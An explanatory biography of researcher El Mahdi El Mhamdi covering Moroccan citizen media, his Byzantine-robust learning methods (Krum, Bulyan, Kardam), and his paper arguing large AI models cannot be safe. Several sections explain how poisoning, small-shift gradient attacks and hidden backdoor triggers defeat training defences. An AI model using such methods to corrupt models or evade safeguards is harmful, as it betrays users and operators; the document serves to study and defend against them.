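# El Mahdi El Mhamdi: education, career and main works

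## Who is El Mahdi El Mhamdi, and what did he do before his doctorate?

El Mahdi El Mhamdi is a Moroccan-born machine learning researcher. His main contribution is a set of methods that let many computers train one model together even when some send false data. He took his doctorate at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, then worked at Google, and has been a professor at École Polytechnique, the French engineering school where he was once a student. Before his doctorate, he researched solar cells and, by his own account, helped found Mamfakinch, a Moroccan citizen-media site that grew out of the 2011 protests.

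The main dates of his career:

- February 2011: Mamfakinch goes online.
- 2012: El Mhamdi graduates from École Polytechnique, according to his own profile. Research in physics follows, as does Wandida, a collection of online science tutorials that he launched.
- November 2019: the publisher EDP Sciences brings out *Le Fabuleux Chantier*, a book he co-wrote on the scientific and social problems of processing information on a large scale.
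- 6 March 2020: he defends his EPFL thesis (2020), written under the computer scientist Rachid Guerraoui.
- December 2020: he is at Google Brain, one of Google's research teams, and is its only employee in Europe working with the company's ethical AI team, as Swissinfo reported in *What happens when Google fires its ethics expert?*
- February 2023: he leaves Google. The two jobs had overlapped: École Polytechnique's magazine, Polytechnique Insights, on its page *El Mahdi El Mhamdi*, describes him as an assistant professor at the school and a Google research scientist at once.
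- 2025: he publishes two papers on data poisoning with Bouaziz and Usunier, which appear on IP Paris' page *el mahdi el mhamdi*, the research listing of the university group that includes École Polytechnique.

### How many computers train one model

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of them. To train a model, a computer feeds it some data, measures how far its predictions are from the right answers, and works out how a small change to each parameter would reduce that error. The list of those changes is the gradient. The computer applies the changes and repeats the process many times with fresh data. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *The Byzantine Generals’ Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019), El Mhamdi describes the error as a surface that rises and dips above a flat plane. Each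 point on the plane is one setting of the parameters, the height of the surface above it is the error, and the gradient gives the slope, so training is a walk downhill. For a neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, the surface has many valleys, some much deeper than others. If someone interferes with the training, it may well end in a shallow valley, where the error is higher.

In his EPFL lecture slides, which share the title of his 2020 thesis, *Robust Distributed Learning*, El Mhamdi gives two reasons why one machine is rarely enough for machine learning. The first is computing power, which he illustrates with a 2012 newspaper story about 16,000 computers that learned to identify a cat. The second is that the data come from some 3.9 billion internet users worldwide. The thesis makes the more general point that useful data seldom sit in one place, so learners have a strong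 incentive to work together.

In the usual arrangement a central server holds the parameters and sends a copy to each of n participants, which the literature calls workers. Each worker computes a gradient on its own data and returns it. The server then takes the average and updates the model:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × (gradient 1 + gradient 2 + … + gradient n) / n

The minus sign is there because the gradient is defined as the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the server has to move the opposite way. The word "gradient" is also used more loosely, including by El Mhamdi in the interview, to mean the "update", or the correction itself. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines the gradients, and the simplest one is the average. Averaging makes sense if every worker draws honest random samples from the same data, because each gradient is then noisy but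 correct on average, and averaging many of them cancels much of the noise.

A single extreme value can distort an average. Suppose that nine workers out of ten send an instruction to raise some parameter by 1, and the tenth sends an instruction to lower it by 109. The average is −10, so the model moves in the wrong direction, ten times as far as the honest workers' instructions would have moved it in the right one. In the Future of Life Institute interview, El Mhamdi gives the example of a billionaire entering a room of modestly paid academics, which makes everybody in the room a millionaire on average. With salaries the problem is easy to fix, because one can rank them and take the middle one. But a gradient is a list of perhaps a billion numbers, and there is no obvious way to rank such lists. El Mhamdi spent much of his doctorate on this problem.

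A Byzantine participant is a worker that may send anything. The name comes from a puzzle about generals of the Byzantine army who surround a city and must all attack or all retreat. Suppose there are three generals, A, B and C, and C secretly works for the city. A favours attack and B favours retreat. C tells A that he will attack and tells B that he will retreat, so A and B each count a majority for their own plan, and A attacks alone. Comparing C's messages afterwards doesn't help, because when B reports that C promised to retreat, A cannot tell whether C lied to one of them or B is lying about what C said. With unsigned messages, no procedure can guarantee agreement if a third or more of the generals are corrupt.

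Computer scientists adopted the term for faults of every kind, because a method that withstands the worst behaviour also withstands milder faults. In El Mhamdi's thesis, it covers software bugs and communication delays as well as hackers. The attackers he considers may collude, and they may see every gradient the honest workers send before choosing their own. They cannot alter those gradients or send messages in another worker's name.

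Data poisoning is another way to attack a model, in which the attacker adds or alters training data without tampering with the training system itself. El Mhamdi distinguishes it from attacks that show a trained model a misleading input and from attacks that extract private information from the model. His usual example of poisoning is a parent searching for medical advice on vaccines on a video platform that learns from its users' behaviour which clips to recommend. Most users who come across an anti-vaccine clip there will dislike or flag it, and their reactions generate gradients that push the model away from the clip. A few very active accounts that promote the clip generate gradients that push the model towards it.

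Lucas Perry, the interviewer, asked how twenty such accounts could outweigh ten thousand ordinary ones. El Mhamdi answered that an account which comments early, draws many replies and becomes a reference on its topic may produce a much larger gradient than someone who clicks once. He said he did not know how far this holds on any real platform, because academics could only speculate about the big companies' systems. His group had worked with public recommendation data instead.

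Mathematically, the two threats can be treated as one. In his slides, El Mhamdi counts any source of gradients as a worker, including a social media account, so a source of bad data is a bad worker. A participant that computes correctly on poisoned data is then one kind of Byzantine participant, and probably not the most dangerous kind, since others may send numbers that no real data would produce. An aggregation rule that tolerates a certain number of Byzantine participants therefore tolerates the same number of poisoned ones. The rule still needs an honest majority, and El Mhamdi acknowledged in the interview that on some topics, including vaccines, the people who post may not supply one.

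### École Polytechnique and Mamfakinch

El Mhamdi came to computer science late. According to his own profile, the source for most of his early years, he was schooled in physics, mathematics and philosophy in Morocco, then attended École Polytechnique and graduated in 2012. The profile also places the founding of Mamfakinch after his graduation, but Iddins (2018), in *Mamfakinch*, the main scholarly study of the site, has it online on 17 February 2011. Its co-founder Hisham Almiraat gives the same date in *Their Eyes On Us*, a first-hand account for the campaign group Privacy International.

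The earlier date is right. Iddins, who was living in Rabat at the time, followed the site from its first days and describes its first posts, and by July 2012 the site had already won a prize for a year's work. If El Mhamdi was a founder, he was still a student at the time, so his profile probably doesn't list events in strict order.

The site began three days before the largest protests of Morocco's Arab Spring, on 20 February 2011, which gave the country's pro-democracy movement its name. Iddins translates "mamfakinch", a slogan of the protesters, as "no concessions"; others prefer "we won't give up". The founders modelled the site on Nawaat, a Tunisian site. Most of the Moroccan protesters, however, wanted to limit the monarchy's power rather than carry out a revolution as the Tunisians had. The site published 28 posts on its first day, starting with an open letter to King Mohammed VI calling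 for a new constitution and a parliamentary monarchy. Most of the others were endorsements of the coming demonstration from parties, trade unions and human rights groups, ranging from Marxists to Islamists.

Much of Mamfakinch's early work was checking and correcting reports. The state news agency falsely announced that the organisers had cancelled the demonstration, and rumours circulated that a separatist movement was behind it. Mamfakinch responded to both, and on the day of the demonstration it mapped the protests around the country. At its height, the collective had about thirty bloggers, with a core of ten to twelve. They worked through mailing lists and shared documents, translated articles between languages, and hosted the site on a server in Switzerland.

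The site later took up other causes. In March 2012, 16-year-old Amina Filali killed herself after being forced to marry the man who had raped her. Demonstrators protested against Article 475 of the penal code, which was often read as letting a rapist escape punishment by marrying his victim. Mamfakinch's members reported live from the sit-ins and ministers' press conferences, gathered testimony and pressed foreign broadcasters to cover the case. In January 2014 parliament voted unanimously to remove the clause. Iddins cautions against giving the site too much credit, since women's groups had already campaigned against the article for years.

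In July 2012 Mamfakinch won one of two $10,000 Breaking Borders Awards, which Google and the bloggers' network Global Voices gave for defending free speech online. In Global Voices' *Announcing the Winners of the Breaking Borders Awards* (2012), the organisers called Mamfakinch by far the most popular citizen-media portal in Morocco and credited it with over a million unique visitors in twelve months. Boorstin (2012), writing for Google in *breaking borders for free expression*, recalled that Mamfakinch had started as a "crazy idea". Almiraat later wrote that the site had reached a million visitors within a few weeks of its launch, but the 2012 account is closer to the events and more likely to be right.

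The attack that broke up the group came the same month. According to Almiraat, he and about fifteen co-editors received an email on 13 July 2012 with the subject "Denunciation", whose sender begged them not to reveal her name. It linked to a document called "scandal(2).doc". Those who opened the file saw a blank page while a program installed itself in the background. Mamfakinch's technician found the message suspicious and wrote to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which identified the program as Remote Control System, a product of the Milan company Hacking Team. Its operator could read every file on the machine, record each keystroke, collect passwords and switch on the camera and microphone.

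Hacking Team sold the program only to governments, according to Citizen Lab's *Mapping Hacking Team’s “Untraceable” Spyware* (2014), and the same researchers listed Morocco among 21 governments they suspected of using it. Documents later leaked from the company confirmed that the Moroccan government was a user, as Privacy International's *Facing the Truth* reports. This evidence doesn't identify who emailed the editors, but it leaves few candidates other than the Moroccan government. A Moroccan ministry responded to the accusations by requesting an investigation of the people who had made them.

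Many contributors wrote under pseudonyms to protect their careers and families, and the spyware meant they could no longer be sure of staying anonymous. According to Almiraat, thirty volunteers had started the site, and three were left a few months after the attack. The site stopped publishing in 2014.

El Mhamdi's own part in the site is hard to trace. Iddins counts three founders but names only Almiraat, who also uses the name Hisham Khribchi, and Global Voices also named only him. Iddins names other members, including Samia Errazzouki, Zineb Belmkaddem, Nizar Bennamate and Omar Radi, but not El Mhamdi. This is weak evidence that he wasn't a co-founder, since two founders are unnamed and members used pseudonyms. But El Mhamdi himself is the only source for his role as co-founder, and what he wrote or did for the site remains unknown.

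### Solar cells and Wandida

His first scientific papers were on the condensed-matter physics of solar cells, not machine learning. EPFL's author page *El Mhamdi, El Mahdi* lists two, alongside his later work on Byzantine participants. Both concern a design in which a very thin film of disordered silicon covers a wafer of crystalline silicon. Sunlight frees electric charges in the wafer, and the film helps to keep them from being lost at the wafer's surface. Light can also damage the boundary between the two materials, and one paper is about whether that damage is reversible. The other is about the contact between the film and a transparent layer of zinc oxide that carries the current away, and how this contact affects measurements of the charges' lifetime. A third title on the page, "Renewable energies: intermittence", comes from the same period.

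Wandida, the tutorials project, also dates from the years before his doctorate. The doctorate must have begun around 2015 or 2016, since El Mhamdi's slides from about 2019 list him as a fourth-year student. By then he had left his work on solar cells for EPFL's Distributed Computing Laboratory, where researchers routinely worked on the Byzantine generals problem.

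## What did he show at EPFL about learning from unreliable participants?

El Mhamdi wrote his thesis, *Robust Distributed Learning*, under the supervision of Rachid Guerraoui. Most of it is about participants that fail as a whole, and it presents three methods for handling them: Krum, Bulyan and Kardam. The rest is about single neurons that fail inside a network.

His co-authors on Krum were Peva Blanchard, Guerraoui and Julien Stainer. The computer-science bibliography dblp, in its *BibTeX records*, lists Guerraoui and Sébastien Rouault as his co-authors on Bulyan, and Georgios Damaskinos, Guerraoui, Rhicheek Patra and Mahsa Taziki on Kardam. His co-authors on later papers included Arsany Guirguis and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, the co-author of *Le Fabuleux Chantier*.

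### Krum

Averaging gives no protection at all. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that an attacker who controls a single worker can make the average come out as any list of numbers whatever. The attacker only has to send

n × (the desired result) − (the sum of the other workers' gradients)

If nine of ten workers send 1, the hostile worker can make the average −10 by sending 10 × (−10) − 9 = −109, the value used in the previous section's example. Weighted averages fail in the same way unless the server gives the hostile worker a weight of zero, which requires knowing which worker is hostile.

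The server could instead pick the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. That works against one attacker but not against two. Suppose five honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for some parameter. One attacker sends −100, which drags the average down, and the other sends −15.8, which is exactly the average of all seven values. The average of a set of points always has the smallest sum of squared distances to them, so the server picks −15.8. A safer rule would examine every group of n − f gradients, where n is the number of workers and f is the number that may be Byzantine, and keep the most compact group. But with 39 workers and f = 18, there are more than 62 billion groups at every step.

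Krum, which takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire, combines the two ideas at a manageable cost:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every two gradients.
2. It gives each gradient a score, the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. It updates the model with the lowest-scoring gradient and ignores the others.

The method needs n to be greater than 2f + 2, so seven workers are just enough for two attackers. If both attackers send −10, the average of the seven values is about −2.1, and the parameter moves the wrong way. Krum compares each value with its three nearest neighbours:

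| Value | Three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 (sent twice) | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.09 |
| −10 (sent twice) | −10, 0.9, 1.0 | 239.81 |

Krum picks 1.0. Each attacker's score is based on its distances to its three nearest neighbours. Only one of these is an accomplice, at distance zero, so the other two are honest values, which make its score too high for Krum to pick it. The condition on n ensures that honest values count towards every attacker's score, however many attackers there are.

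Krum can still select an attacker's gradient if it is close to the honest ones. The proof accounts for this, because a selected gradient's score can be no higher than any honest gradient's, which limits how far it can be from them. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that Krum's choice points, on average, less than 90 degrees from the true gradient, so training still makes progress.

The guarantee requires the noise in the honest gradients to be smaller than the length of the true gradient divided by a factor that depends on n and f. Much of the later dispute is about this requirement. For seven workers and two attackers the factor is about 7.3, so the noise must stay below roughly 14% of the true gradient's length. In the example it is about 10%. Workers can reduce the noise by computing each gradient on more data, but the true gradient shrinks as training nears its end, which makes the condition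 harder to meet.

### Bulyan and the price of protection

The example has one parameter, but real models have millions or billions. Krum uses only the total distance between two gradients, which doesn't show how the difference is spread across parameters. If honest gradients typically vary by σ in each of d parameters, their total distance from the true gradient is about σ × √d. An attacker can put all of that distance into one parameter. In a model with 1.75 million parameters, √d is about 1,300, so the attacker can shift a single parameter by about 1,300 times the usual variation while staying no farther from the true gradient than an honest worker.

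In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault argued that Krum's guarantee of convergence is not enough, because training may converge to a shallow minimum of the loss function where the model performs badly.

Their remedy, Bulyan, works on top of a rule such as Krum. *FedGraM* (2025), a paper on a newer defence, describes Bulyan's two stages. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, each time setting aside the gradient it selects, until it has n − 2f of them. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected gradients' values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median. With seven workers and one attacker, for instance, the server selects five gradients. If their values for some parameter are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and, from the attacker, 30, the median is 1.1, the three closest values are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and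 the result is 1.1. An attacker can no longer take the total deviation that Krum tolerates across many parameters and put it all into one.

Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f hostile ones, so that honest values outnumber hostile ones among those it selects. It can therefore tolerate just under a quarter of the workers being hostile, while Krum can tolerate almost half, so someone who fears that a third are hostile cannot use Bulyan.

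The three researchers tried an attack of this kind on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. The attackers saw the honest gradients and, according to El Mhamdi's slides, used ordinary linear regression to build a harmful gradient that the server would still accept. He says the attack defeats the median as well as Krum.

In the 2019 systems paper *AGGREGATHOR*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues examined how much time the protection adds to training. They built both defences into TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. They used Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients instead of keeping one, because discarding all the other workers' gradients slows training. The experiment used 19 workers and one server, each with two eight-core processors, to train a network with 1.75 million parameters to classify CIFAR-10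 images. The settings allowed for four hostile workers, but every worker in this comparison was honest.

Ordinary TensorFlow took 3 minutes 9 seconds to reach half of its final accuracy. Multi-Krum took 19% longer and Bulyan 43% longer. The framework itself accounted for 7 percentage points of each slowdown, since it was that much slower than TensorFlow even with plain averaging. The relative slowdown should fall for larger models, because workers spend more time computing gradients, but it rises with the number of workers, because the server has to compare every pair of gradients.

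In another test a single worker sent corrupted data. Training under ordinary TensorFlow broke down, while AggregaThor did about as well as TensorFlow does without any attacker. The team also found that TensorFlow let any worker run code on any other machine, so a hostile worker could overwrite the shared parameters. No aggregation rule protects against that, so they had to patch the software.

### Late gradients and failing neurons

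Krum and Bulyan require the server to wait for every worker before each update. On phones or slow connections this may take a long time, so in asynchronous training the server uses each gradient as soon as it arrives, and has no set of gradients to compare. El Mhamdi and his co-authors proved that no asynchronous method can tolerate even one Byzantine worker if there is no limit on delays or on how much a worker may contribute.

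Kardam avoids this by limiting how often a worker may contribute. The server also checks how much a worker's gradient has changed relative to the change in the model since that worker's last contribution. An honest worker's gradient should not change sharply when the model has barely changed, so the server ignores workers whose rate of change is unusually high. It also gives less weight to gradients computed on an old version of the model.

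Kardam has held up less well than Krum. *Zeno++* (2019) objected that Kardam needs more than two thirds of the workers to be honest and has to verify who sent each gradient. The tests in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) are more damaging. With three hostile workers, Kardam filtered out about the same share of honest gradients as of hostile ones, and under one attack training failed at every setting tried. Both papers proposed rival methods, which was a reason to look for weaknesses in Kardam, but El Mhamdi concedes much of the criticism in his slides, where he calls the rate-of-change test "very naive" and the limit on participation probably too strict.

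The last part of the thesis addresses the same question within the model itself. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) treated a neural network as a distributed system whose neurons may stop working or send arbitrary values. Testing every case is infeasible because there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten failing neurons out of a thousand, and each would have to be tried on every possible input, so they derived an upper limit on the output error. For neurons that stop, this limit depends on how many fail and in which layer, the size of the layers, the strength of the connections and how sharply each neuron responds to its input. A failure in an early layer can do more harm because each later layer may amplify the error.

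A worst-case limit like this can far exceed the error that usually occurs. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) therefore gave a second limit, on the expected error when neurons stop at random, though they acknowledged that it too may look pessimistic in the average case. They intended the work for future hardware in which neurons are physical components and individual failures would be routine.

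### Small attacks and the replies to them

The most serious objection to Krum and Bulyan was that attackers could succeed while hardly deviating from the honest workers. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) described an attack in which the hostile workers all send the same gradient, which differs from the honest average by a small multiple of the normal variation in every parameter. In the earlier example of seven workers, if both attackers send 0.91 instead of −10, their score is 0.008, the lowest of the seven, and Krum picks their value.

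This does no harm with one parameter, since 0.91 is within the honest range, but the small shifts add up over millions of parameters. Two honest gradients are both noisy, so the squared distance between them is about 2 × d × σ². If a hostile gradient differs from the average by z × σ in every parameter, its squared distance from an honest one is only about (1 + z²) × d × σ². The attackers therefore look more typical than the honest workers whenever z is below 1. Bulyan's second stage doesn't catch them either, because no single value stands out.

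This also weakens an argument from the AggregaThor paper. Damaskinos and colleagues estimated that attacking Multi-Krum takes about 10²⁰ operations per step for a model with a billion parameters and a hundred workers, so Multi-Krum alone would be enough against attackers with modest computing power. But that estimate applies to the regression attack, and the newer attack requires calculating little more than an average and a standard deviation.

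The attack does not refute the Krum theorem, because when the honest noise is as small as the theorem requires, a shift of about that size can't reverse the update. The attack works where the noise is large compared with the gradient, and the disagreement is about how often that happens. El Mhamdi answered in his slides that the gradient becomes small only near the end of training, so one can stop early. He added that his group had tried the attack on Bulyan and reached the same accuracy as without it. He also rightly noted there that experiments can show a method is vulnerable but can't prove it safe, so his own test doesn't establish Bulyan's safety.

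A better defence was to reduce the noise in the gradients. In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, which dblp dates to 2021, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had each worker send momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, instead of only the latest gradient. If each new gradient counts for 10% of the average, and the true gradient changes slowly, the noise falls to about 23% of what it was. Honest workers then agree more closely, which makes it harder, but not impossible, for attackers to hide among them.

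Rouault (2022) wrote in his own EPFL thesis, *Practical Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, that problems in the construction or the assumptions of the earlier rules had made them "very vulnerable to attacks in practice".

### When honest participants disagree

The Krum proof also assumes that all honest workers draw their data from the same source. *A Little Is Enough* pointed out that every defence of the time made this assumption. But the phones of people in different countries, for example, hold different data, so their honest gradients differ too.

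*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), which El Mhamdi co-wrote, gives an example of how Krum can fail. Of five honest workers, three send 1 and two send 0, so the honest average is 0.6. Two attackers also send 0. Each 0 now has three identical neighbours and therefore a score of zero, so Krum picks 0 instead of the honest majority's 1, even though the attackers sent only what an honest worker might have sent.

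*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2021), by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui, Guirguis, Hoang, Rouault and Sadegh Farhadkhani, addressed the case where participants hold different data, messages arrive late and there is no central server. Bareilles and colleagues credit it with proving that robust distributed learning is equivalent to robust mean estimation, the problem of estimating the honest participants' average when some of the numbers are false. Any limit on one problem therefore applies to the other, a result El Mhamdi used in his later work on lower bounds.

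Other researchers found a partial fix, described in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). The server first replaces each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, itself included, and only then applies a rule such as Krum. In the example, every 0 becomes 0.2 and every 1 becomes 0.6. Krum picks 0.2, which is still 0.4 away from the honest average. With seven workers, two of them attackers, no rule can guarantee a smaller error relative to how much the honest workers disagree.

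### Krum and Bulyan in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both as standard points of reference. Multi-Krum has largely replaced the original Krum in practice because experiments show it is faster and more robust, and Bareilles and colleagues set out to explain why. They measure a rule by the worst-case value of the squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest gradients. Lower is better, and Krum scores 1.5 in the example above.

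For 19 workers with four attackers, their formulas give a range of 1.5 to 7.9 for Krum's worst case. The upper limit is only slightly lower than the 8.2 from the formula in *Fixing by Mixing*. For Multi-Krum, averaging 15 gradients, the range is 1.45 to 4.7. Multi-Krum's guarantee is clearly better than Krum's, but the ranges overlap, so the theory does not yet prove that its actual worst case is better.

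Bareilles and colleagues call this the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but that seems to conflict with earlier work. The AggregaThor paper, also co-written by El Mhamdi, announced a proof in 2019, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analysed a close variant that works for any f below n/2. The earlier proofs used other definitions of robustness, so the claim probably holds only for the newest definition.

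NIST, the American standards agency, states in its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) that determined attackers can get past Byzantine-resilient aggregation rules by designing their updates to satisfy the server's checks. It discusses these rules in general and doesn't name Krum or Bulyan. According to NIST, limiting the size of gradients or adding differential privacy helps to some extent but usually makes the model less accurate. Differential privacy guarantees that one person's data barely affect the result. NIST also notes that attackers usually need to control a large share of the participants to ruin a model's overall accuracy. Attacks that change its answers on a few chosen inputs are a separate danger.

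## What did he do at Google, and why did he leave?

El Mhamdi was at Google Brain by December 2020, but it is not known when he joined or when he became an assistant professor at École Polytechnique. An undated Polytechnique Insights profile lists both jobs. It was written after November 2019, since it mentions a book from that month as already published, and presumably before he left Google in February 2023. He kept his academic job when he left, so his return to academic life was a return to full-time academic work. École Polytechnique's *Strengthening international research in IA with an Alliance Visiting Professorship* (2026) still describes him as a professor there.

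Little has been published about his projects at Google, but his contact with the ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, put him close to a well-known dispute. In late 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for doing so, and in December the company ended her employment, calling it a resignation. Mitchell lost her job in February 2021. Google put Marian Croak in charge of its responsible AI work, and she promised to double the size of the ethics team.

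### The dispute over his affiliation

El Mhamdi told Bloomberg, in an investigation carried by Insurance Journal (*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, 2023), that he left because Google refused to face ethical issues in AI directly. To stay there, he said, "you have to serve the system and not contradict it". Google had questioned his taking part in a paper on the limits of large AI models under the company's name. He could have defended the work internally, but he offered to drop the Google affiliation and sign as an academic.

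The paper, *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, came out in September 2022 and was revised in 2023. It complains in a footnote that Google's approval system had long held it up because one of its authors also worked there. This supports El Mhamdi's account, though he co-wrote the paper. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary for products outside its cloud business, but not for research papers. If so, Google could review a paper warning about a product more strictly than the product itself.

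He left while Google was rushing to add chatbots to its products. Its leaders had declared a "code red" in December 2022, after the success of ChatGPT, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. According to Bloomberg's sources, the company's head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, had overruled members of her team who judged that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai said that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who made the decision.

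Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority, and a spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles. Neither statement addressed El Mhamdi's case, so the account of his departure comes only from him.

Google's reason for objecting to the paper is also unknown, but the text contains some plausible ones. It lists search, video recommendations and phone keyboards, all Google businesses, among the dangerous uses of large models. It also accuses large technology companies of skewing their researchers' publications, and compares this to the tobacco industry's disinformation campaigns.

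### The case against large models

El Mhamdi had seven co-authors, all of whom worked or had worked at EPFL: Farhadkhani, Guerraoui, Hoang, Rouault, Nirupam Gupta, Rafael Pinot and John Stephan. Bloomberg summed up their result as a proof that a model cannot be large, robust and private at once. The paper is more cautious. It surveys lower bounds, proofs that no method can push an error below a certain level, and argues that together they make a compelling case against the possibility of very accurate models with strong security.

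The argument starts from the training data, most of which is written by people on the internet. Many accounts are fake, and the paper cites a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. The data also contain private information, and an accurate model seems to need to memorise much of what it reads. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2020 that when a dataset contains many rare cases, a learner may have to memorise them to come close to the best possible accuracy. Language is full of rare cases, since most sentences occur only once.

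Users also differ from one another because they write about different things in different ways, and because each supplies very little data compared with the size of the model. If a user supplies m pieces of text to a model with d parameters, and gradients vary by σ in each parameter, the user's average gradient typically lies σ × √(d/m) from the one that unlimited text would give. For 10,000 sentences and a trillion parameters, this distance is 10,000σ. So even two people with identical habits would send very different gradients.

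According to the paper, the problem is solvable without these differences. If all users draw as much data as they like from one common source, an honest majority is enough for secure training. But the paper calls this assumption about the data, which the proof of Krum also relies on, dangerously unrealistic for language.

The next step relies on the 2021 result that secure training and secure averaging are equivalent. One direction is easy to show. Suppose each user holds a list of numbers, and the model's error for that user is the squared distance between its parameters and the list. The parameters with the smallest total error are the average of all the lists, so a method that could train every kind of model securely would also have to compute averages securely.

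This leaves room for a method that works for language models and fails on other problems. According to the paper, some models may be exceptions, such as one that learns nothing, but there is no clear reason why transformers, the networks behind most language models, should be a drastic exception. This is a reasonable challenge to the view that transformers are safe, but it doesn't prove that they are unsafe.

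A second gap is that the averaging results concern users who send false gradients, while most people who contribute to a language model only write text. A poisoner is one kind of Byzantine participant, but it isn't obvious that poisoning can do as much damage as false gradients, because a poisoner has to commit to a dataset and can't change it at every step. In 2022, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui, Hoang and Oscar Villemaud proved that a poisoner can bring the model to about the same final state as false gradients can. Their proof covers linear and logistic regression, two simple kinds of model, in a system where each user also has a personal model, and it requires the false gradients to settle at a fixed value. Large neural networks are far from meeting those conditions. El Mhamdi later took up the question in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, one of the 2025 papers that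 IP Paris lists.

### The limit on privacy

In differential privacy, two numbers, ε and δ, set how much one person's data may affect the result. For every possible set of results,

probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without them + δ

The standard definition requires the same with the two probabilities exchanged. If we ignore δ, which should be tiny, an ε of 0.1 means that including someone's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely. An ε of 3 allows it to become 20 times as likely. With an ε of 14, which the paper cites from Apple's iOS 10, the factor is 1.2 million, so the guarantee offers little protection.

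The usual way to get such a guarantee is to add random noise. If no user's list is longer than Δ, one user among N can move the average by roughly Δ/N, so the noise has to be large enough to hide a shift of that size. The shift could be in any direction, so every one of the d parameters needs noise, and the total squared error comes to around d × Δ²/N². The theorem in the paper, which adapts an earlier one, shows that no private method can do much better on every dataset:

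squared error ≥ constant × d × Δ² / (N² × (log 2d)⁴)

The constant depends on ε and δ. According to the paper, Δ should grow like √d, which would make the error grow like d²/N². The paper concludes that an accurate private model needs far more users than parameters, which is impossible for a model with trillions of parameters.

They leave out the logarithm at this point, even though it is large. With four billion users and a trillion parameters, d²/N² is 62,500, but (log 2d)⁴ is about 640,000 if the logarithm is natural. The theorem doesn't specify the constant either. So the bound describes how the error grows with the size of the model, but we can't use it to calculate how inaccurate any real model has to be.

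El Mhamdi and his co-authors also think that differential privacy protects too little even where it works, because other people's data often contains information about you. Parents write about their children, and a relative's DNA can identify a criminal. El Mhamdi and his co-authors are more critical of federated learning, in which phones keep their data and send only gradients. A model trained this way can still memorise what people typed, though many papers call the method "privacy-preserving". Google researchers had reported in 2018 that they used federated learning on keyboards at a global scale.

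### The limit on protection from poisoning

The poisoning bound adapts a result that El Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) proved in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*. Its proof needs only two scenarios that look the same to the server.

Suppose ten users each send a number between −1 and 1, and one of them is hostile. Nine send −1 and one sends 1.

- In the first scenario the user who sent 1 is hostile. The honest average is −1.
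- In the second scenario that user is honest and one of the other nine is hostile. The honest users sent eight times −1 and once 1, so their average is −7/9, or about −0.78.

The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. Since the two correct answers are 2/9 apart, that answer is wrong by at least 1/9 in one of the cases. More computing power doesn't help, because the data doesn't contain the information needed to tell the cases apart.

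With N users, f of them hostile, and lists of length up to Δ, the same reasoning gives

error ≥ f × Δ / (N − f)

El Mhamdi and his coauthors apply this to a model with 10¹² parameters and one hostile user in a thousand, a proportion they call extremely optimistic given the number of fake accounts. If honest gradients vary by about 1 in each parameter, Δ is √(10¹²), or a million. The error is then at least about 1,000, and the squared error at least about a million. The figure for the squared error comes from the bound in the proof. The stated theorem includes a factor of one half, which gives only half a million, but they add in a footnote that this factor can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

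In their view, even this understates the danger. Honest people also post abuse and falsehoods, and a propaganda campaign can use them to spread its message by rewarding posts that support it. A perfectly secure average of what honest users write would still reproduce that material.

### The call for a moratorium

The paper concludes with a call for a moratorium on the large-scale development, deployment and sale of large models in the public and private sectors. At the very least, it argues, people should frown on the wide use of such models, especially when companies rush them out. It also calls for regulators to require testing before release, as for drugs and vaccines, and for investment in secure datasets of reliable human judgements.

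Some of the dangers they describe do not depend on their two theorems. For example, a messaging app may encrypt a message when it is sent, but the phone's keyboard has already processed the text. Another danger is the model's trainer. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a hidden trigger that no practical test will find. El Mhamdi and his co-authors therefore favour training without a central server. The 2021 paper offers a way to do this that works as long as fewer than a third of the machines are hostile.

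### Do the limits apply to real models?

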